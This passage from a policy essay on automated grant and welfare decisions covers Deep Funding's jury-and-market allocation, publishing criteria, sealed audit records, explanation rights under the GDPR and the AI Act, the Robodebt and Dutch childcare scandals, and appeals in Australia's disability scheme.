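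Paying jurors would avoid the conflict of interest. If the 13 questions take ten minutes each, 50 jurors would need about 108 hours in total, which would cost $10,800 at $100 an hour. That is 3% of the fund and less than half of the $25,000 the organisers budgeted for a contest among model builders. Payment might attract people who care only about the money, so the fund would have to test their answers, as it must with volunteers.

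The organisers have also considered asking jurors only which project is better, not by how much. Jurors seem to be best at that kind of comparison, and the change would have prevented the 999-fold answer. The organisers kept the question of how much because they feared that money would otherwise be spread too evenly, rewarding people who split one project into several repositories.

Gasquez suggests fixing the distribution in advance and having jurors and models determine only the order. Under Zipf's law, for example, second place gets half as much as first place, third place gets a third as much, and so on. With 98 repositories, first place would receive about $68,000. At the time of the organisers' update, the market leader had 3.3%, or about $11,600. A fixed distribution removes the effect of extreme answers, but whoever chooses it then has more influence over the amounts than the jury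 does.

The organisers rely mainly on traders to deter manipulation. They give the example of a repository that buys tokens until the market price implies its work is 100% original. If the jury then says 80%, each token is worth 80 cents, and the repository loses up to 20 cents on each one it bought. But the example omits the repository's gain. With a 10% share of the funding, it would keep the $7,000 that should have gone to its dependencies, so the manipulation is profitable unless moving the price takes at least 35,000 tokens. It might take far fewer in a market with very little trading.

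As another defence, Gitcoin's rules for the round allow an evaluator's judgment to replace the market's price where prices are volatile or manipulation seems likely. This could stop an obvious attack, but it also lets the people who run the jury overrule the market in the cases where the most money is in dispute. The rules should therefore require them to publish each override with their reasons.

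None of these changes would show whether Deep Funding allocates money well. Gasquez complains that the programme has no way to test this and asks why it does not pay projects according to the jury's comparisons, without a market. The organisers could test it directly by calculating several allocations, such as the market's, the jury's and an equal split, and showing them unlabelled to experts who took no part in the round. If these experts did not clearly prefer the market's allocation to the jury's, the organisers could drop the market and save its cost.

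## Publishing the procedure and hearing appeals

Reviewers, planted errors and juries all work inside the institution, where a refused applicant cannot see them. To get a mistake corrected, she needs a published procedure detailed enough for her to recognise the mistake, and a way to appeal to someone who can change the result.

### What to publish, and for whom

Applicants, auditors, courts and the general public need different information, and they need it at different times.

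| Information | Who needs it most | When |
|---|---|---|
| Which stages use a model | Applicants, the public | Before anyone applies |
| Eligibility rules and criteria | Applicants, the public | Before anyone applies |
| Exact model, version, instructions and cut-off | Auditors, courts | From the start of the round until the last appeal ends |
| Test results, with wrong awards and wrong refusals shown separately | The public, auditors | Before the round and after each update |
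| Reasons for one decision | The applicant, and a court if she appeals | With the decision |
| How often reviewers override the model | Auditors, the public | After each round |

A court may need to reconstruct a decision a year later, when the supplier may have withdrawn the model. Even if the model is still available, running it again could give a different score. The fund should therefore keep the text the model received, its output and its version number.

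An override rate means little on its own, so the fund should also publish the share of planted errors that reviewers catch and the average time they spend on a file. The reasons for individual decisions should stay private, since they often include details about income or health.

### When openness helps people game the criteria

Publishing an income limit does little harm if the fund checks incomes against tax records. Publishing the exact instructions for a model that scores prose is riskier. An applicant could give the same instructions to the same model and revise her essay until the score stopped rising, much as Deep Funding's contestants tuned their entries to the jury's published answers.

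If a fund keeps its selection criteria secret, honest applicants have to guess at them, while people who know a former employee or can pay a consultant may find them out anyway. Outsiders also can't object to a bad criterion they have never seen.

A fund can publish its criteria and their rough weights in plain language, and withhold the model's name and exact instructions until the round is over. This works only if the fund changes the instructions before the next round. To test how much secrecy helps, it could have a model rewrite 200 unsuccessful applications twice, once with the secret instructions and once with only the public criteria. If about the same number would win either way, the fund gains little by keeping the instructions secret.

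### A sealed record of each evaluation

Bicakci's April 2026 proposal is a middle course that keeps the model and criteria secret but lets auditors verify their use. It relies on hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from files. A file's hash changes if anyone alters even a single comma, but it does not reveal the file's contents.

The record builds up in four steps:

1. Before the round, the agency approves a model, scoring criteria, instructions and software, and publishes their hashes in a public log.
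2. When an application arrives, the agency records a hash of the original file and another of the cleaned text that the model will read.
3. The model runs in a sealed part of the processor, which even the computer's operator cannot look into. The processor signs a statement of which model and criteria it loaded.
4. The score and the model's written reasons leave the sealed area with a signature and a timestamp, and go into a log where any later change or deletion would show.

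Anyone with this record and the published hashes can check that the agency used the approved model and criteria, that it evaluated the file the applicant submitted, and that nobody changed the score afterwards. An applicant who suspects that an official lowered her score could check this without trusting the agency.

She could not learn whether the score was fair. Bicakci acknowledges that if the criteria favour a certain style of proposal, the record proves only that the agency applied the flawed criteria consistently. It also doesn't show whether the model is accurate or whether its training made it biased. The guarantee also depends on the processor's manufacturer and on whoever keeps the list of approved hashes. Bicakci would prefer an independent body to keep the list, because an agency that keeps its own has a conflict of interest.

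Another gap is that a human panel makes the final award and the agency records that decision separately, so the panel could favour its friends without changing the model's record. The signature also shows only that a score came from the approved model, not that it was the only score the model produced. Since scores vary between runs, an official could run a friend's application ten times and log the best result. To prevent this, the sealed software would have to number every run and the log would have to show all the numbers.

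The proposal is an untested design with no measured costs. It would be most useful where people suspect tampering, as they might at a procurement agency under investigation for corruption. It would do very little for an applicant who only wants to know why she got 71 points.

### A register that named the decision-maker

Several Dutch cities publish registers describing the algorithms they use. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) examined one city's entry for Avola, a tool that helps caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. Avola applies written legal rules and does not learn from data, so it should be easier to explain than a language model. The researchers worked with four municipal staff, two people from the municipal ombudsman and two from civil society organisations.

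The register stressed that a caseworker makes the final decision. One participant pointed out that the register could not show the conditions under which caseworkers decide. They might be short of time, or reluctant to disagree with Avola because they would have to write a justification for quality-assurance staff to check. The researchers did not observe caseworkers at work, so neither the study nor the register shows whether caseworkers defer to the tool.

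The entry also gave no findings from the risk assessments, only a "yes" to show that the city had assessed the effects on data protection and another for fundamental rights. When the city let the researchers read the fundamental rights assessment, they found no evidence of violations, but also no error rate. Asked how it measured errors, the city had answered that they were "so marginal that no number can be attached". A municipal employee attributed such gaps to a lack of expertise or resources.

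Complaints went to the caseworker responsible for the case. De Troya and colleagues warn that if the city handles each complaint separately, it may never notice that many have the same cause. An ombudsman or campaign group could request more documents under freedom of information law, but those documents would not include an error rate if nobody had calculated one.

Eight participants and one tool are a narrow basis for judging registers in general. Registers may still help inside government, since officials filling in an entry must at least find out which systems they run. A more useful entry for Avola would have said how many files each caseworker handles in a day, how often caseworkers depart from the tool's advice, and how many complaints led to a different result.

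### The right to an explanation

European law already gives some applicants a right to more than a register entry. Under Article 15 of the GDPR, a person subject to an automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice explained what this means in February 2025, in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a credit-rating company. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet, using an automated assessment, had rated her credit too poor. Dun & Bradstreet relied on trade secrecy to limit what it told her.

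The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because an ordinary person could not understand either. The judges suggested that the company might instead tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must show it to the regulator or the court, which then decides how much the person may see.

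This kind of explanation works well for a simple rule. If a benefits office writes "you would have qualified if your recorded monthly income had been $140 lower", the applicant can check the recorded income against her payslips. An explanation is harder to give when a model has scored an essay. "You scored 71 and the cut-off was 74" is accurate but gives the applicant nothing to dispute. If the fund asks the model for its reasons, the model may give plausible ones that had no effect on the score. The fund could explain the score more reliably by rescoring altered versions of the application, as in the test for suspect passages, and reporting which changes mattered, but this would be too expensive to do for every refusal.

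Like the SCHUFA judgment, the GDPR right mainly helps people affected by decisions that were in substance automated. Article 86 of the AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes based on a high-risk system's output. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

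Article 86, like the other rules for high-risk systems, probably will not help applicants before December 2027. It also gives them only a right to an explanation, so a person who learns that the model misread her income still needs another law to get the decision changed.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, used no AI, but it made people disprove a computer's result. Software took a person's annual income figure from the tax office, divided it by 26 to get a fortnightly average, and compared that average with the income the person had reported to the benefits agency each fortnight.

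Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then lost her job, claimed unemployment benefit and truthfully reported no income. The averaging assigns her A$1,000 of income every fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000. Before Robodebt, staff would have investigated such a discrepancy, for example by contacting her employer. Under the scheme, the agency wrote to recipients asking them to explain it, sometimes with payslips that were years old. If they could not, or had never received the letter, the agency treated the average as their actual income and demanded money back.

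In 2021 the Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. In 2023 a Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging did not fit the law.

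Some people appealed and won. From March 2017, members of the administrative tribunal ruled that averaged income could not prove a debt. The government did not challenge these rulings in a higher court, where a judgment would have been public and binding. The tribunal's first-level decisions were not public, so other recipients and their lawyers could not easily learn of them. Each successful appeal cancelled only that person's debt, and the scheme kept using the method for more than two years after the first such ruling.

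### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

In the Netherlands, parents received childcare benefits in advance and later had to prove that they had paid their share of the costs. If they could not account for a small part, the tax authority often reclaimed the whole year's benefit, which could come to tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 the authority also used a self-learning model to choose applications for manual checks. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, which the Dutch data protection authority later found discriminatory. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the staff who checked these applications had no information about why the model had picked them, so they did not know what to look for.

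An early warning came in March 2017, when a legal adviser inside the tax authority wrote that it had acted wrongly towards a group of parents and should compensate them. That August the National Ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of 232 families and also recommended compensation. The authority did not follow either recommendation at the time. The courts also gave parents little help, because the highest administrative court accepted the all-or-nothing repayments until October 2019.

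A parliamentary committee concluded in its December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. The government resigned the next month. The authorities have since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

The model selected whom to investigate, but the law and the burden of proof caused much of the harm. Even an unbiased model would have flagged some honest parents, who could then have lost everything over one missing receipt. In both countries, officials also had evidence from tribunals, lawyers or an ombudsman that the method was wrong, but they continued to treat each complaint as an isolated case.

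### What a working appeal needs

When the fund refuses an application, it should send the applicant a letter that says so, discloses that a model took part, and explains how to appeal without a lawyer and by when. There should also be a limit on how long applicants wait for a decision, since an institution can otherwise avoid appeals by never deciding. Australia recently adopted such a limit for the National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS), which pays for support for people with permanent and significant disability. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) explains that if the agency running the scheme does not answer a request to reassess someone's support within 90 days, the law treats the request as refused, and the person can seek a review.

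The reasons for a decision should include the facts it rests on, so that the applicant can correct any that are wrong. An institution can fairly ask a new applicant to show that she qualifies, but it should look up records that the government already holds. When it wants money back, it should have to prove the debt. The same Australian amendments partly meet this standard. The agency must notify a person of a debt and explain it, give her 28 days to respond, and then explain any decision to recover the money. Someone who has not kept a record in the required format can offer other evidence that she received the service.

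The appeal should then go to someone who did not make the first decision. Because of the automation bias discussed earlier, the reviewer should read the file and form a view before seeing the model's score. If a complaint returns to the original caseworker, as in the Dutch city, the caseworker has to admit a mistake to uphold it.

The new reviewer also needs the power to change the result, and the fund needs to hold back money for successful appeals. The example fund wrongly refused 200 people and rightly refused 17,800. If one in ten of the first group and one in a hundred of the second appeal, there will be 198 appeals. If reviewers overturn 60% of the wrong refusals and 5% of the right ones, of those appealed, about 21 appeals will succeed and the fund will need to hold back about $105,000. At an hour per appeal, reviewing them all will take about 200 hours.

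Finally, when an appeal succeeds, the fund should look for other people affected by the same error. Suppose that 40 of the 200 wrong refusals happened because the model counted one-off insurance payments as regular income. At the rates above, each of the 40 has a 6% chance of appealing and winning, so appeals alone would help two or three of them. But the chance that at least one will win is 92% (1 − 0.94⁴⁰). The fund can then search all its refusals for insurance payments and correct the other cases without waiting for anyone to complain. Robodebt lacked this step, which is the cheapest way to make a small number of appeals useful.

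### Computer-generated disability budgets in Australia

Australia is preparing to calculate disability budgets by a standard method, so the power to change a result is now a practical question. Under the plans in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *New Framework Planning Rules* (2026), an assessor from the National Disability Insurance Agency (NDIA), which runs the NDIS, will interview each participant using a structured questionnaire. Fixed rules will then turn the answers into a budget, using price lists for some supports and estimated hours of help for others. The government has postponed the start from mid-2026 to April 2027 and expects to have moved everyone to the new system by December 2030. Participants stay on the existing process until they move.

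In December 2025, Guardian Australia reported that a computer program would generate NDIS plans and that staff would have no discretion to amend them. According to Barrett's *AI in the NDIS*, the NDIA has consistently said that trained staff approve plans. Both can be true, because staff can approve a budget without having the power to change it. Barrett cites reporting that if a number looks wrong, staff can only ask for a new assessment with different inputs. The August 2026 consultation paper is compatible with this, since it has an official review the budget while approving the plan, and the remedy for a disputed assessment report is a replacement assessment.

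Accounts of the tribunal's powers also differ. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Reviews and appeals under the new way of planning (from mid-2026)* (2026) states that the Administrative Review Tribunal will stand "in the shoes of the original decision maker", with the same powers. It says the tribunal can check whether the assessment captured the person's needs and whether officials applied the budget rules correctly, and can arrange a replacement assessment. But a second Guardian Australia report says an NDIA manager told staff that, on the agency's legal advice, the tribunal could only send a plan back for another assessment.

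The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. If officials cannot change the calculated amount, a tribunal with the same powers cannot change it either. A participant could then win an appeal if the assessor had recorded her needs wrongly or somebody had misapplied the rules, but she would apparently have no remedy if the assessment was accurate and the method gave too little for needs like hers. A replacement assessment can also lower her assessed needs, which may discourage people from asking for one even when the first assessment was wrong.

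Until the government publishes the final rules, nobody outside it can be certain what a tribunal will be able to alter, so this is only the likely position. The department planned to publish drafts of all eight sets of rules, and details of the calculation, later in 2026. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *NDIS Rules* (2026) reports that many of the 1,518 people and organisations that responded to an earlier consultation wanted more information about these matters.

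A separate law gives the NDIA wider powers to automate its decisions. According to the NDIA's *Securing the NDIS for future generations* (2026), Parliament passed it on 19 August 2026 and the Governor-General signed it the next day. In May, University of Technology Sydney researchers Brennan, Sacher and Santow had objected in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* (2026) that the original bill allowed computers to make decisions that call for judgment. They believed no Australian law had explicitly done this before.

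Brennan and colleagues also objected that only the NDIA's chief executive could replace a computer's decision with a better one. The chief executive could not delegate this power and did not have to consider every request. With more than 700,000 people in the scheme, one office could examine only a tiny share of the mistakes. The bill stated that it did not limit other rights of review, but Brennan and colleagues feared that it would limit them in practice, because the chief executive cannot review his or her own decisions. They wanted ordinary officers to be able to correct errors.

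The government amended the bill twice before it passed, and its summaries of the amendments list no change to this power. The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) does describe a new duty to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start, and an independent review in 2029 that must examine rights of appeal. Seven days is hardly long enough to test a system or challenge it in court.

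Brennan and colleagues describe a tool that Australia uses to set funding for older people's care. Human assessors must accept its results. By March 2026 people had made 834 requests for review, demand for advocates' help had risen by half, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman was investigating. The number of requests does not show how many of the tool's results were wrong.

### Why few appeals do not show few errors

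An institution can make many mistakes and still receive few appeals. American health insurance offers good evidence of this, because insurers have to report both refusals and appeals. The research organisation KFF found that people with plans bought through the federal marketplace appealed fewer than 1% of refused claims in 2023. When people did appeal, insurers reversed 44% of the refusals.

Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run for older and disabled people, refused 3.2 million requests to approve treatment in advance that year. Patients or their doctors appealed about 12% of these refusals, and insurers fully or partly reversed 82% of those appealed. Appeals therefore changed about 300,000 refusals, while 2.8 million were never appealed.

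Appeals alone cannot show how many of the 2.8 million unchallenged refusals were mistakes. The share is probably below 82%, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, and some appeals succeed only because a doctor sends a document that was missing the first time. Still, it would be wrong to assume that all the unchallenged refusals were correct.

People may fail to appeal because they don't know they can, are too ill or busy, or believe the computer must be right. Some cannot tell that anything is wrong. Brennan and colleagues cite an estimate by Australia's national auditor that a system for calculating pensions underpaid people by a total of A$1.33 billion between July 2021 and June 2024. A pensioner who receives slightly too little each fortnight has no obvious reason to check the calculation.

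In the example fund, estimating the error rate from the 21 successful appeals among 18,000 refusals would give 0.12%. The true rate is 1.1%, about nine times as high, and 188 of the 200 people wrongly refused would still have nothing. A rise in appeals can also be good news. Twice as many people might appeal because the fund writes clearer letters, even though its model is no worse.

The random sample of refusals described earlier gives a better estimate because it does not depend on who complains. If the sample shows that the model wrongly refuses second-language applicants as often as everyone else, but they appeal half as often, the disparity arises in the appeals process. The fund could then translate its letters, or telephone some of the people it has refused and offer to start an appeal for them.
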